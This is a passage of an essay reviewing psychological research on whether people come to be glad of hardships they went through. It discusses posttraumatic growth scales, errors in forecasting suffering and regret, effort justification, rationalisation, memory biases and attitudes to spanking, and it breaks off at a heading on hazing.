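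Researchers who still use the inventory have become more careful about what they claim. *Guilt, shame, and fear in relation to posttraumatic growth through psychological flexibility* (2026) stresses that the growth is "perceived" and accepts that scores do not establish a lasting change in behaviour or personality. In *Do we really know if adversity makes us stronger?*, published by ISSEP, a society for existential psychology, a critic who has worked on the question for ten years argues that research has not yet settled whether adversity can produce lasting positive change. That seems to me a better summary of the evidence than Boals's claim that genuine growth is rare.

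### People who got worse

A simpler fault of the inventory is that nobody can use it to report a decline. If the flood drove the woman apart from her neighbours, she has to circle 0, the same answer as someone whose friendships did not change.

This can make a group appear to have grown when it has not. Suppose a trauma makes 50 people better by three points on every statement and another 50 worse by the same amount. The average change is zero, but the first 50 each score 63 on the inventory and the other 50 each score 0, so the average score is 31.5. Half the group would pass the cutoff that Dale and colleagues used, and the researchers could not know that the other half had been harmed.

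In a master's thesis, *Two Sides to Every Trauma*, Novoa (2010) asked participants in three studies to recall a significant negative event and report both growth and decline. Up to 16% reported more decline than growth. Growth and decline together also predicted well-being better than growth alone did. The same person may, for instance, value life more after an illness but trust people less.

People who complete Novoa's version still judge their own change, so their answers may still be inaccurate. But those who were harmed can now report it.

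### Growth without gladness

Even if the critics are wrong and survivors' reports of growth are accurate, it doesn't follow that survivors are glad of what happened. The inventory covers only whether some good came of it. Tedeschi and Calhoun themselves write that people who grow through a tragedy usually value the good that came out of the struggle but do not see the event as desirable.

Some survivors go further and say they would not undo the hardship. Tedeschi and Calhoun quote the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who said of his cancer that, looking back, "I wouldn't change anything". He said he had learned a lot and would not have met his wife without the illness. He endorsed the illness in retrospect, though at least partly because he was attached to someone he met through it.

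Bereaved parents can report growth without being glad of what caused it. In one study of such parents that Tedeschi and Calhoun cite, the average score on the inventory was 60, well above the cutoff of 46. By that standard the typical parent had grown, but very few of the parents can have preferred a world in which their child had died.

The rabbi Harold Kushner believed that he had gained from his son's death, but he said he would give up everything he had gained to have his son back. His son died at 14 of a rare genetic illness, and JTA, a Jewish news agency, reports that the death inspired Kushner's best-known book, *When Bad Things Happen to Good People* (1981). Calhoun and Tedeschi cite Kushner when they discuss survivors who wish that it could all be undone.

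## Errors in predicting suffering and regret

Someone can look back on a hardship more kindly than she expected without having grown from it, because she may have expected it to be worse than it was. In many studies of affective forecasting (predicting one's own future feelings), people overestimate how unhappy a bad event will make them, or for how long. This error is called the impact bias.

This error can lead people to avoid a hardship they would have borne well. Suppose that in November Marta expects the remaining eight months at the college to lower her happiness by three points on a ten-point scale, for a total loss of 3 × 8 = 24. In fact, staying would lower it by three points for two months and by one point for the other six, as she gets used to the work and makes friends, for a total loss of 3 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 12. If finishing the year is worth 18 to her on the same scale, she would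 do better to stay, but she would decide to leave based on her forecast. If her parents let her leave, she won't find out that the forecast was wrong.

If someone is made to stay somewhere for a year and it is less dreadful than she feared, she will be relieved. She may call this relief gladness, although she has learned only that she overestimated how bad the year would be.

### Why people expect to suffer for longer than they do

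One cause is focalism, the tendency to think only about the event and forget everything else that will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine how they will feel after a big win. They think about the game and forget the deadline at work and the car that needs fixing. In an earlier experiment by Wilson and others, fans overestimated how often they would think about the result, which helped explain why they overestimated its effect on their happiness. They overestimated this effect by less when they first wrote out how they would spend the days after the game.

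The same thing happens with disasters. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) describes a mother who tries to imagine her life seven years after the death of her youngest child. She will probably not think of her other child playing a dancing banana in the school play, and it would seem perverse if she did. But the play will happen, and it may take up her attention for an hour or so.

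People also forget how well they cope. Someone whose fiancé leaves her may decide within weeks that he was never right for her. Gilbert and colleagues call such defences the "psychological immune system", and the failure to anticipate them "immune neglect". They think these defences work best unnoticed, since an excuse stops helping once a person recognises it as an excuse. This would explain why people who have recovered many times still don't expect to.

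People may also overestimate their future suffering because they imagine a worse event than the one that occurs, or because they base the prediction on their first reaction and adjust too little for the passing of time. They may hold mistaken theories about what makes them unhappy, which poor memory keeps them from correcting. Some exaggerate on purpose, such as a student who motivates herself to revise by telling herself that failing algebra will ruin her life.

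Most of these errors should affect forecasts of good and bad events equally, but immune neglect should affect only forecasts of bad events, because people don't need to explain away good ones.

### Break-ups, lost jobs and a lost election

Gilbert and colleagues tested these ideas in six studies. The first three compared people's forecasts of their happiness after real events with how happy people actually were, on a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

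| Event | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| A break-up, up to two months later | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Refusal of tenure, in the first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Refusal of tenure, after six to ten years | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| Defeat of one's candidate, a month later | 4.07 | 5.33 |

The 194 students who predicted how happy they would be after a break-up had never been through one. Their average happiness was 5.27, and they expected a break-up to lower it by well over a point. But the 36 students whose relationships had recently ended were about as happy as the 194. This comparison is less reliable because some of the 36 had presumably ended the relationship themselves. Students who take rejection badly may also be underrepresented among the 36 because, as the researchers point out, they may cling to their partners or avoid having any.

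At the University of Texas, 33 assistant professors predicted how they would feel if they were refused tenure (a permanent post), and 20 people whom the university had refused tenure in the previous ten years reported how they actually felt. The assistant professors expected to be more unhappy in the first five years than the people refused tenure reported being, but their predictions for the next five years were roughly right.

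Gilbert and colleagues conclude that the tenure decision did not have a dramatic effect on happiness. However, the people who had been refused tenure were less happy than their colleagues who had it, by 0.53 points in the first five years and 0.59 in the next five. Only seven of the refusals were recent, so these differences could easily be due to chance, but they could also be real and lasting. The results are some evidence that the assistant professors overestimated the harm of being refused, but very little evidence that it did no harm.

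In the election study, the same people made the forecast and reported the result. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost the 1994 election for governor of Texas to George W. Bush, expected to be less happy a month after a defeat, but they were not. Before Bush had taken office, they had also come to think better of him, which they had not predicted. The researchers could reach only 25 of the original 57 voters, so this result also rests on very few people.

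Across the three studies, the overestimate was much larger for bad events than for good ones. Expressed as a correlation, it was about 0.4 for bad events and at most 0.12 for good ones. Immune neglect would produce this difference, but the researchers accept another explanation, that the bad events were more extreme.

### Rejections that are easy to explain away

To test immune neglect more directly, Gilbert and colleagues created disappointments in the laboratory and varied how easily people could dismiss them.

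In one experiment, women applied for a small job that paid $25. Some were told that a single business student would decide, using questions that had little to do with the work. Others were told that three business students would decide, using relevant questions, and would reject them only if all three independently agreed. Both groups predicted that ten minutes after a rejection they would be about two points less happy on a scale from 1 to 10. All the women were then rejected. Ten minutes later, those rejected by the panel were 1.26 points less happy, while those rejected by the single student were no less happy. The women had not foreseen that an unfair decision would be easier to get over.

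Another experiment suggests that people do not always overestimate how bad they will feel. Students with high self-esteem were told they had the dullest of three personality types. When a computer had supposedly made the judgement, they felt much better than other students had predicted (5.31 against 3.40). When two experienced clinicians had supposedly made it, they felt slightly worse than predicted (3.80 against 4.36). The clinician group had only five students, so the figure is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the theory that people recover faster than they expect from things they can explain away, and perhaps only from those.

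If so, the kind of hardship matters. Marta could tell herself that a chef who shouts at everyone is a bully, and feel better by the weekend, but a patient teacher's careful judgment that she had no talent for cooking might stay with her for years.

### How much of the error comes from the question

In most forecasting studies, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be in general. After the event, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) suspected in *Accuracy and Artifact* that people misunderstand the first question. Someone who has just imagined her candidate losing may think the researcher wants to know how she will feel about the loss.

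Before the 2008 American presidential election, 394 students predicted how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted about 3 on a scale from 1 to 9, whether asked about their happiness in general or about the result. After the election, those who reported their happiness in general were much happier than they had predicted. Those who reported how happy they were about Obama's victory felt almost exactly as they had expected. Across all the students, forecasts correlated very strongly with later feelings about the result (0.89) but only weakly with later happiness in general (0.30).

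Levine and colleagues then asked other students how they had understood such a question. At least three-quarters of those asked about their happiness in general thought the question was about how they would feel about the election.

Misunderstanding may not account for the whole error. In a study of exam grades, 77% of students did worse than they had hoped. On average, those who had answered the usual question predicted 4.42 and later reported 6.36, an error of 1.94 points. For other students, the researchers made the meaning clearer by first asking separately how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their mood. These students were wrong by 0.63 points, so roughly a third of the error remained. Some of that third may still be misunderstanding, because when the researchers asked another group how they had understood the clearer version, between 32% and 39% still took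 it to be about the grade.

Levine and colleagues also combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. The average overestimate depended on how and when the researchers asked about people's actual feelings.

| Question after the event | Asked at once | Asked after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| How happy are you in general? | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| How happy are you about the event? | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Only the figure of 0.80 was clearly different from zero.

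### The reply, and what both sides accept

Wilson and Gilbert, in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), objected that this analysis left out many studies that contradicted it, misclassified others, and included experiments designed to reduce the bias. Levine, Lench and colleagues, in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), report the results with these corrections. The overestimate of feelings about an event after a delay rises from 0.37 to 0.53. For feelings straight afterwards, it rises from about zero to 0.35 or 0.50, depending on which disputed studies are included.

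Levine and colleagues reject many of these corrections and correctly stress that the overestimate is still largest when people report their general happiness after a delay. But if the critics are right about the individual studies, people predict their feelings about an event less accurately than the original article claimed. Both analyses also rely on only seven studies that asked people about the event after a delay.

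Part of the dispute is about what counts as a delay. In the 1998 research, women read a newspaper story about a baby who suffocated in a playpen, answered a couple of questions about how well written it was, and then said how upset they felt. They were less upset than others had predicted. Wilson and Gilbert consider this an immediate reaction. Levine and colleagues repeated the study with a similar story and varied what people did between reading it and rating their feelings. Forecasters predicted they would rate their bad feelings at 4.92 out of 9. People who gave their ratings immediately after reading reported 4.33, which could differ from the forecast by chance. People who answered questions about the writing first reported 3.41, and people who first watched a neutral two-minute video reported 2.93.

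Apparently, two minutes spent on something else is enough to turn a fairly accurate forecast into a bad one. This supports Levine's view that people can predict quite well how they will feel about an event while they are thinking about it. It also supports focalism, because people fail to foresee how soon they will be thinking about something else.

Dore et al. (2016) tested forecasts over much longer periods, using a ten-year study of Americans' feelings about the attacks of 11 September 2001. They found that people could predict those feelings accurately even years ahead. Later research on elections and exams has again found that people predict the intensity of their feelings about an event better than their general happiness.

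Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their overall happiness, and this forecast matters most to someone deciding whether to go through a hard year. Marta may be right about how miserable she will be when the chef is shouting at her and still overestimate how unhappy she will be for the rest of the week.

### Where adaptation stops

All of these studies concern events that are soon over. A lost election or a bad grade hurts at first and then matters less, but some hardships continue day after day.

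Adaptation is the return of well-being towards its earlier level after an event. Gilbert and colleagues cite evidence that even paralysis affects long-term happiness less than one would expect. The best-known evidence is a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and others, in which paralysed accident victims' average happiness rating was above the middle of the scale but clearly below that of the comparison group. Many people wrongly remember the study as showing that the victims were as happy as anyone else. The study also had no record of how happy they had been before their accidents.

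Some large surveys interview the same people every year, so they can track satisfaction with life before and after someone becomes disabled. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), the psychologist Richard Lucas used a German and a British survey to do this. He found that people's satisfaction fell, more steeply if the disability was severe, and on average hardly recovered in the following years. The economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee analysed the British survey in *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2008) and found more recovery than Lucas had, but it was still only partial, and it was smaller for severe disabilities than for moderate ones.

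Unemployment can also have lasting effects. Lucas and others reported in *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004) that Germans who lost their jobs became much less satisfied with their lives and then partly recovered, but on average did not return to their old level, even after finding work again. Perhaps they had become less confident that they could keep a job.

Widowed people in the same German survey did better. Their satisfaction fell sharply around the time of the death, then climbed back close to its earlier level over several years. But a widow may be as satisfied with her life as she used to be and still miss her husband every day.

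These averages combine people who recovered completely with others who never did. They also leave out people who died or became too ill to answer, so the true averages may be worse.

Focalism suggests one reason why people may not adapt to some conditions. People get over a disappointment partly because their attention moves to other things, but chronic pain keeps drawing their attention back. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* argues that people underestimate the importance of conditions that are hard to imagine and resistant to adaptation, and names mental illness and chronic pain as the most likely examples. If that is right, healthy people can also underestimate how much they would suffer, and someone may agree too readily to a risk of lasting pain because she can't imagine what it is like after more than a year.

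### What doctors think and what disabled people report

*Doctors share views on patients with disability* (Slomski, 2021) reports a survey of 714 American physicians in which more than 80% said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people. Lisa Iezzoni, who led the research and has multiple sclerosis, says that most disabled people consider their quality of life good and do not see their lives as tragic.

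For *The Disability Paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed people with serious and persistent disabilities, and just over half called their quality of life good or excellent. For *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Jason Riis and colleagues asked dialysis patients to report their mood at various moments during an ordinary week. They found no sign that the patients were less happy than healthy people, who had expected dialysis to make them much more miserable.

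The doctors and the patients can both be right, because the doctors were making a comparison. Suppose that an accident lowers a man's satisfaction with life from 8 to 6.5 out of 10. He can sincerely say that his life is good even though his doctor is correct that it is worse than it was. The yearly surveys suggest that such a fall is common among people who become disabled as adults. They provide much less evidence about people disabled since birth, who have no earlier level for comparison.

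Doctors would be wrong to infer from disabled people's lower average life satisfaction that a particular patient's life is bad, or that she no longer cares about ordinary things. According to Slomski, many surgeons assume that a woman who uses a wheelchair and has early breast cancer would prefer to have the breast removed, because they think she doesn't care about her appearance. Surveys of average life satisfaction can't justify that assumption.

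Lower average satisfaction also doesn't show that the impairment itself is the cause. As Iezzoni says, disabled people have to get around in a world that was not designed for them. If a man's satisfaction fell because he lost his job and can't get into his friends' houses, a lift and a fair employer might restore much of it. People can also be content with their lives and still prefer not to be disabled, as the activists who would take Hahn and Belt's "magic pill" showed.

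So a forecast can exaggerate a real harm. In the earlier example, Marta expected a harm of 24 from the rest of the year, when the actual harm was 12. If the benefit of finishing had been only 10, she would have been right to leave despite overestimating the harm. The fact that people usually overestimate their suffering therefore isn't enough to show that she should stay. Someone would also have to estimate the harm that remains after correcting the error and compare it with what she stands to gain.

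### Regret that never arrives

People also try to predict regret. Marta's parents may have told her that if she left, she would regret it for the rest of her life.

In psychology, regret usually means the painful feeling that one should have chosen differently. This is narrower than Wallace's "all-in regret", which is a preference about how things went, regardless of who decided them. Marta did not choose to stay at the college, so she may wish the year had never happened without regretting any decision. Research on regret is therefore most informative about hardships that people chose to accept or refuse.

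Like other unpleasant feelings, regret is often weaker than people expect. In *Looking Forward to Looking Backward* (2004), Daniel Gilbert, Carey Morewedge and others compared anticipated regret with the regret people felt after a near miss. Passengers on an underground railway expected to feel much worse if they missed a train by a moment than if they missed it by several minutes. Among passengers who had actually missed one, how narrowly they missed it made much less difference. They also blamed themselves less than others had predicted, often because they could find something else to blame. Students who narrowly lost a contest also felt less regret than students had expected.

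Levine and colleagues included two of these studies in their meta-analysis, in which people overestimated their regret by 0.69 and 0.81 standard deviations. The second figure comes from people who answered immediately after the event, so it is harder to argue that their minds had moved on to other things. Regret therefore seems to be an exception to the pattern Levine and colleagues found for emotions in general.

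But missing a train means a wait of only a few minutes, and people may be better or worse at predicting how they will feel about leaving a college or a marriage. Even if people also overestimate regret over large decisions, that would not settle what Marta should do, because she may overestimate how much she would regret staying, and her parents may overestimate just as badly how much she would regret leaving.

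### Things done and things left undone

The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found that what people regret most changes with time (*The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, 1994). When people considered the past week, their biggest regret was about equally likely to be something they had done or something they had failed to do. When they considered their whole lives, a large majority chose something they had not done, such as going to university or telling someone they loved them.

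Gilovich and Medvec offer several explanations. People repair the consequences of bad actions by apologising, resigning or getting divorced, and they can often find a consolation, such as the children of an unhappy marriage. Inaction is harder to repair, and the reasons for it become harder to recall. A man who was too frightened at 20 to audition for drama school may be unable at 50 to remember what he was so afraid of, so his decision now looks feeble. He can also imagine unlimited success in the career he never had, whereas the consequences of a bad action are known and limited.

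The last explanation is a reason to treat such regrets with caution. The man compares his actual life with one in which the audition went well. He does not know how he would have felt after ten years of unpaid bills and small parts, and he might well have regretted that too.

Later research supports the pattern, with some qualifications. *Revisiting the Temporal Pattern of Regret in Action Versus Inaction* (Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman, 2022) repeated four of the original studies with a large online sample of Americans and found the same pattern in most of them, but weaker. *Regrets of the Typical American* (Mike Morrison and Neal Roese, 2011) asked a national sample to describe one important regret each. Actions and inactions were about equally common, but regrets about inaction had lasted longer. Critics have also pointed out that people may feel more wistfulness than pain about old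 missed chances.

It is also often unclear whether a choice counts as an action or a failure to act. If Marta had left the college, she would have acted by enrolling elsewhere, but she would also have failed to finish the year. Gilovich and Medvec's finding could predict that her regret would fade or that it would grow, depending on how her choice is described.

### Too much work and too little

If most lasting regrets were about avoiding effort, they would be a reason to accept hardship. Some surveys of former students seem to support this premise. In 2005, Achieve, an American organisation that campaigns for higher school standards, published a survey of recent high-school leavers called *Rising to the Challenge*. A large majority said they would have worked harder if their school had demanded more of them. Education is also a common answer when researchers ask people about their greatest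 regrets. It ranked first when Neal Roese and Amy Summerville combined several such surveys in *What We Regret Most... and Why* (2005).

However, these people can wish they had worked harder without giving up any evenings now, and they could still use the better qualification today. The school leavers were also predicting how they would have behaved in a stricter school. Some of them might have given up, and pupils who struggled in demanding schools might have said they wanted those schools to demand less.

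Roese and Summerville have a different explanation for why education comes first. They think people feel regret most strongly where they could still do something about it, and an adult can nearly always go back to studying. On that view, the man who regrets leaving school at 16 is responding to an opportunity that is still open, and his regret is weak evidence about whether school should have been harder.

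In *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan asked people about times when they had to choose between work and pleasure. ("Hyperopia", or long-sightedness, is their name for caring too much about the future.) When the choice was recent, people tended to feel guilty about having enjoyed themselves. When it was years in the past, those who had chosen to work were more likely to regret it. University students looking back on a holiday from a year earlier wished more often than those looking back a week that they had travelled more, spent more and worked less. Alumni looking back about forty years felt this more strongly still.

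Kivetz and Keinan think that guilt about a pleasure is sharp but fades quickly, while the sense of having missed out on life builds up slowly. The alumni may also have regretted travelling too little because they could see no harm in a few more weeks at the beach, since they had all graduated and many had presumably had decent careers. Someone who had travelled so much that he failed his exams would be less likely to appear in a survey of alumni, and he might have given a different answer.

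The school leavers wished they had done more of something difficult, while the alumni wished they had done more of something pleasant, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people come to regret whatever was easy. Both groups felt they had missed something they now valued and could no longer easily get. People appear more likely to regret things they left untried, some of which happen to be difficult, but nobody in these studies seems to have wished for the difficulty itself.

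That gives people some reason to try a hard thing they are curious about, particularly if they can stop, but much less reason to make someone continue. By November, Marta had already tried the college. If she had left then, she could have wondered later what the rest of the year would have been like, but not whether she should have tried it.

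## How self-justification and memory make people glad of the past

Marta could be glad of her year at the college even if it taught her nothing and was as bad as she expected. She may have talked herself into thinking well of it because she had suffered for it, or because nobody could undo it. Or she may remember the year as better than it was. Psychologists have looked for these processes in situations where people gained little or nothing, so that a real benefit can't explain a change of opinion.

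### Suffering for something worthless

People often seem to value a thing more if they went through a lot to get it. Psychologists call this effort justification and usually explain it with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts clash, and try to reconcile them. Someone who endures a painful initiation and then finds the group tedious can play down the pain or think better of the group. The worse the pain was, the harder it is to play down, so a more painful initiation should make people like the group more.

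Clubs with harsh initiations might have devoted members simply because only devoted people are willing to join. To rule this out, *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (Aronson and Mills, 1959) randomly assigned 63 women who had volunteered for discussions about the psychology of sex to three groups of 21. Before joining, the women in the first group had to read twelve obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the experimenter. Those in the second read five milder words, such as "virgin", and those in the third read nothing. Everyone then listened through headphones to what they believed was a live discussion. The researchers had recorded it in advance and made it as boring as they could, with speakers who mumbled about the sexual behaviour of animals and contradicted one another.

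The women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales from 0 to 15. The average total was 195.3 after the severe initiation, 171.1 after the mild one and 166.7 with none. Women who went through the severe initiation therefore rated the same recording about 1.4 points higher per scale than those who went through the mild one.

The women may have liked the group more because they were relieved, or because the explicit passages made them expect it to become more interesting. Gerard and Mathewson addressed these explanations in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966) by using electric shocks instead. Severe shocks increased liking for the group among people who thought the shocks were a requirement for joining, but not among people who were told the shocks had another purpose.

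Later results were mixed. *Effects of Initiation Severity and Interest on Group Attitudes* (1974) found that a severe initiation made women, but not men, like the group members more. In *What Does Being Initiated Severely Into a Group do?*, Kamau repeated the original experiment with 70 people and found that the effect of severity depended on whether they were also rewarded for completing the task.

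Marta also had less choice than the people in these experiments. She wanted to leave and couldn't, whereas Aronson and Mills told the women that they didn't have to take the reading test, and one declined. On the usual version of the theory, people who could have refused a hardship have to justify going through it, while people under orders can blame whoever gave the orders.

### A large test of whether choice matters

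Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the role of choice with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the students wrote arguments for a policy they opposed, usually higher tuition fees. The experimenter told some to write the arguments and reminded others that they could refuse. A third group wrote about other university policies that deserved attention.

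If the theory is right, the students who felt free to refuse should have come to support the policy more than those who were following instructions, but they did not. On a scale from 1 to 9, average support was 2.60 among those who felt free to refuse and 2.66 among those following instructions. Both averages were a little higher than the 2.14 among students who wrote about something else.

Writing the arguments therefore seems to have changed people's opinions slightly, whether or not they felt free to refuse. They may have persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons, or the clash between their words and their views may have caused dissonance even without a free choice. Among the students who were free to refuse, those who felt more uncomfortable while writing supported the policy less. This seems to count against the idea that people changed their minds to escape discomfort. But the students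 most opposed to the policy may have been both the most uncomfortable and the hardest to persuade.

Critics replied that the instructed students still felt moderately free, rating their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, accept that this could matter, but they found nine earlier studies in which researchers reported the expected effect even though the comparable group felt freer than this. They also say their results don't disprove dissonance theory, since they tested only one kind of experiment. But the study they set out to repeat had ten people in each group, and most of the others they list had fewer than 25.

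None of the students suffered for anything, so this is only indirect evidence about effort justification. But effort justification relies on the same theory and similarly small experiments, so it may not be much more reliable.

Conscripts are a closer match for Marta than laboratory subjects are, because the state makes them serve. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a preprint that comments on the failed replication, argues from studies of conscription that forced service does not produce the approval the theory predicts. Even if being made to do something shifts people's opinions, the shift may be small. The students who argued for the unpopular policy moved by about one point, only half a point more than those who wrote about something else, and they remained firmly opposed.

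### When there is no way out

A better explanation for gladness about forced hardships may be that people make peace with whatever they can't change. In *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002), students on a photography course printed two of their own pictures and gave one up. The experimenter told some of them that they could swap the prints within the next few days, and the others that their choice was final. Over those days, the students who couldn't swap grew fonder of the print they had kept, relative to the other one, than the students who could. Another group, who only predicted their feelings, did not expect this.

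The students with a final choice might have liked their print more because they had chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second experiment, in which students picked one of two art posters and only then learned whether they could exchange it. After 15 minutes, students who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it higher than before, but students who could exchange theirs did not. When the researchers described the experiment to 89 other students, about two-thirds said they would rather be in the group that could exchange posters.

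The photograph result comes from 25 people and the poster result from 29, and both only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both also concern things people had chosen for themselves. But there are signs of the same process in more serious cases. Patients with a permanent colostomy (a surgical opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag) appear to become more satisfied with life over the first months, while patients who hope to have theirs reversed do not. Hope may keep the second group from adapting, but the groups may also differ in other ways, since surgeons don't assign the operations at random.

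Laws can also take away an option overnight. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) compared people's views just before and just after such changes. San Franciscans surveyed shortly after a ban on selling plastic water bottles were more positive about it than those surveyed shortly before, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. Smokers in Ontario answered two surveys around the time a law banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Those who took the second survey after the law began said that less of their smoking had been in those places than they had said the first time. Those who took it just before the law began gave much the same answer twice.

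None of these people can have benefited much in a few days, but they may have found the new rule milder than they feared, which would be learning rather than rationalisation. Laurin therefore surveyed 621 Americans before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that their attitudes to his presidency improved in the days afterwards, whether or not they said they had recently learned anything that changed their opinion. Even people who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration tended to become more favourable.

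People may start to adjust to an event before it is certain. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons*, argue that the more likely an outcome seems, the more desirable people find it.

Laurin accepts that people often still intensely dislike the way things are, and that the effect varies with the issue. People can also think slightly better of a bottle ban and still be far from glad of it. But her studies show that approval can rise before a change has had time to do any good. The women whom clinics refused an abortion also stopped wishing for one, mostly before they could know how their lives would turn out.

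### Pain that people would rather repeat

Memory can make an experience seem better than it was, even when people have no motive to justify it. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, by Daniel Kahneman and others, reports an experiment in which people held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. They did the same with the other hand, but kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful but less so. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, a clear majority chose the longer one.

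Suppose someone rates their pain every ten seconds in two trials. Both start with a minute at 8 out of 10, and the long one adds half a minute at 6. The total pain is 6 × 8 = 48 in the short trial and 48 + 3 × 6 = 66 in the long one. But people seem to judge a painful episode mainly by its worst moment and its end. These average (8 + 8) ÷ 2 = 8 for the short trial and (8 + 6) ÷ 2 = 7 for the long one, so the trial with more total pain leaves the better memory. Psychologists use the term "duration neglect" for the tendency to give little weight to how long something lasted.

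Doctors have since applied the cold-water findings in a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, which Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman reported in *Memories of Colonoscopy* (2003). At the end of some examinations, the doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for a short while. This prolonged the discomfort but made the last minutes milder, and those patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant. The philosopher John Broome had already asked in *More pain or less?* (1996) whether doctors should do this. Perrett argues in *Preferring more pain to less* (1999) that the cold-water findings pose no serious ethical dilemma.

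If Marta's year ended with a warm June and a farewell dinner, she may remember it more fondly than a diary from February would justify. But a year is much longer than 90 seconds in cold water, so the rule may not apply in the same way. Simon Kemp and others tested it on holidays of about a week in *A Test of the Peak-End Rule With Extended Autobiographical Events* (2008) and found that it was not an especially good predictor of how happy people remembered being. A year also contains many endings, and it isn't obvious which of them would shape Marta's memory.

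### What fades, and what gets darker

Unpleasant feelings also fade from memory faster than pleasant ones. Researchers usually study this by having people keep a diary, rate how each event made them feel, and rate their feelings about it again months or years later. Richard Walker, John Skowronski and Charles Thompson reviewed such studies in *Life Is Pleasant—and Memory Helps to Keep It That Way!* (2003) and found that feelings about bad events typically faded more than feelings about good ones. The effect is fairly well supported, but it is weaker in people with symptoms of depression.

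People can become less upset about a hardship without misremembering it. A trainee who burned her hand in November may be less upset about it in May because the hand has healed, but she need not be glad it happened. Fading feelings explain why people stop minding a hardship better than they explain why people would prefer to have had it.

Memory can also make a past hardship seem worse than it was. *Misremembering colostomies?* compared people who had a colostomy with 100 people whose colostomies had been reversed, and asked both groups to weigh life with a colostomy against a shorter life without one. Someone who considers ten years with a colostomy only as good as eight years without one gives that life a value of 0.8. The former patients gave it a much lower value than the current patients did, although both groups had lived with a colostomy.

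The former patients may have forgotten how well they coped. They may also have been worse off than the people they were compared with, if hoping for a reversal kept them from adapting. Dylan Smith and others avoided this problem in *Mispredicting and Misremembering* (2008) by questioning the same kidney patients twice. After a successful transplant, the patients remembered their quality of life on dialysis as worse than they had reported at the time. Remembering a hardship as worse than it was will make people more relieved that it ended, but is unlikely to make them glad it happened.

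### Audiences who want a happy ending

People also learn which stories others like to hear. The psychologist Dan McAdams calls a story redemptive if something bad in it leads to something good. In *Redemptive Stories and Those Who Tell Them Are Preferred in the U.S.* (2020), Kate McLean and others had Americans read accounts of traumatic events with different endings. Readers preferred the redemptive accounts and the people who told them.

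Suppose Marta notices that her friends enjoy the story of the college when it ends with her own restaurant, and go quiet when it ends with her grandmother's death. She will probably tell the first version more often, and after enough tellings she may believe it. In *"Saying Is Believing"* (1978), Tory Higgins and William Rholes found a similar effect when they asked students to describe a man to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. The students slanted their descriptions to suit the listener, and their later memories and impressions of the man shifted the same way.

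Together, the two findings make it plausible that a culture can teach people to be glad of their hardships, but neither shows it happening. McLean's readers judged other people's stories, and the students in the older experiment described a stranger. A survivor may also tell a happy version of what happened without believing it.

### Approval of physical punishment

Many people whose parents hit them defend it, often by saying that it did them no harm. In the General Social Survey of American adults, more than eight in ten agreed in 1986 that a child sometimes needs "a good, hard spanking", and about seven in ten still agreed in the mid-2010s. Most of these adults had presumably been spanked themselves, but the question is about children in general, so it does not measure whether they are glad of their own spankings.

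Kirby Deater-Deckard and others followed American children for eight years in *The Development of Attitudes About Physical Punishment* (2003). Teenagers whose mothers had spanked them approved of spanking more than those whose mothers had not. But the teenagers who grew up without it also tended to think well of what their own parents had done. Since each group endorsed its own upbringing, the spanked teenagers' approval may not be good evidence that spanking helped them.

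Effort justification doesn't explain very well why people who were punished as children approve of punishment. If they approved in order to justify what they had suffered, those who suffered most should approve most. But teenagers whose mothers had often spanked them approved no more than those whose mothers had rarely done so, and among children who had been abused, approval was unrelated to how much they had been punished. The teenagers may have absorbed their parents' idea of what is normal, or may not have wanted to think badly of them.

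Research gives little support to the idea that spanking is good for children. *Spanking and Child Outcomes* (2016), by Elizabeth Gershoff and Andrew Grogan-Kaylor, combined 75 studies covering about 161,000 children. Spanking was significantly associated with worse results on 13 of 17 outcomes, including aggression and mental health problems, and with better results on none.

Parents may also spank difficult children more, which would make spanking look harmful even if it had no effect. Christopher Ferguson found in *Spanking, Corporal Punishment and Negative Long-Term Outcomes* (2013) that the association between spanking and later problems became very small once researchers adjusted for children's earlier behaviour. Robert Larzelere, a psychologist who has long criticised this research, argues that the same methods make grounding and other mild punishments look harmful too. He also thinks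 a mild smack can work when a young child defies gentler discipline. The dispute is mainly about whether ordinary spanking does a little harm or none. There is no evidence for many defenders' belief that it makes people better adults.

### Approval of hazing

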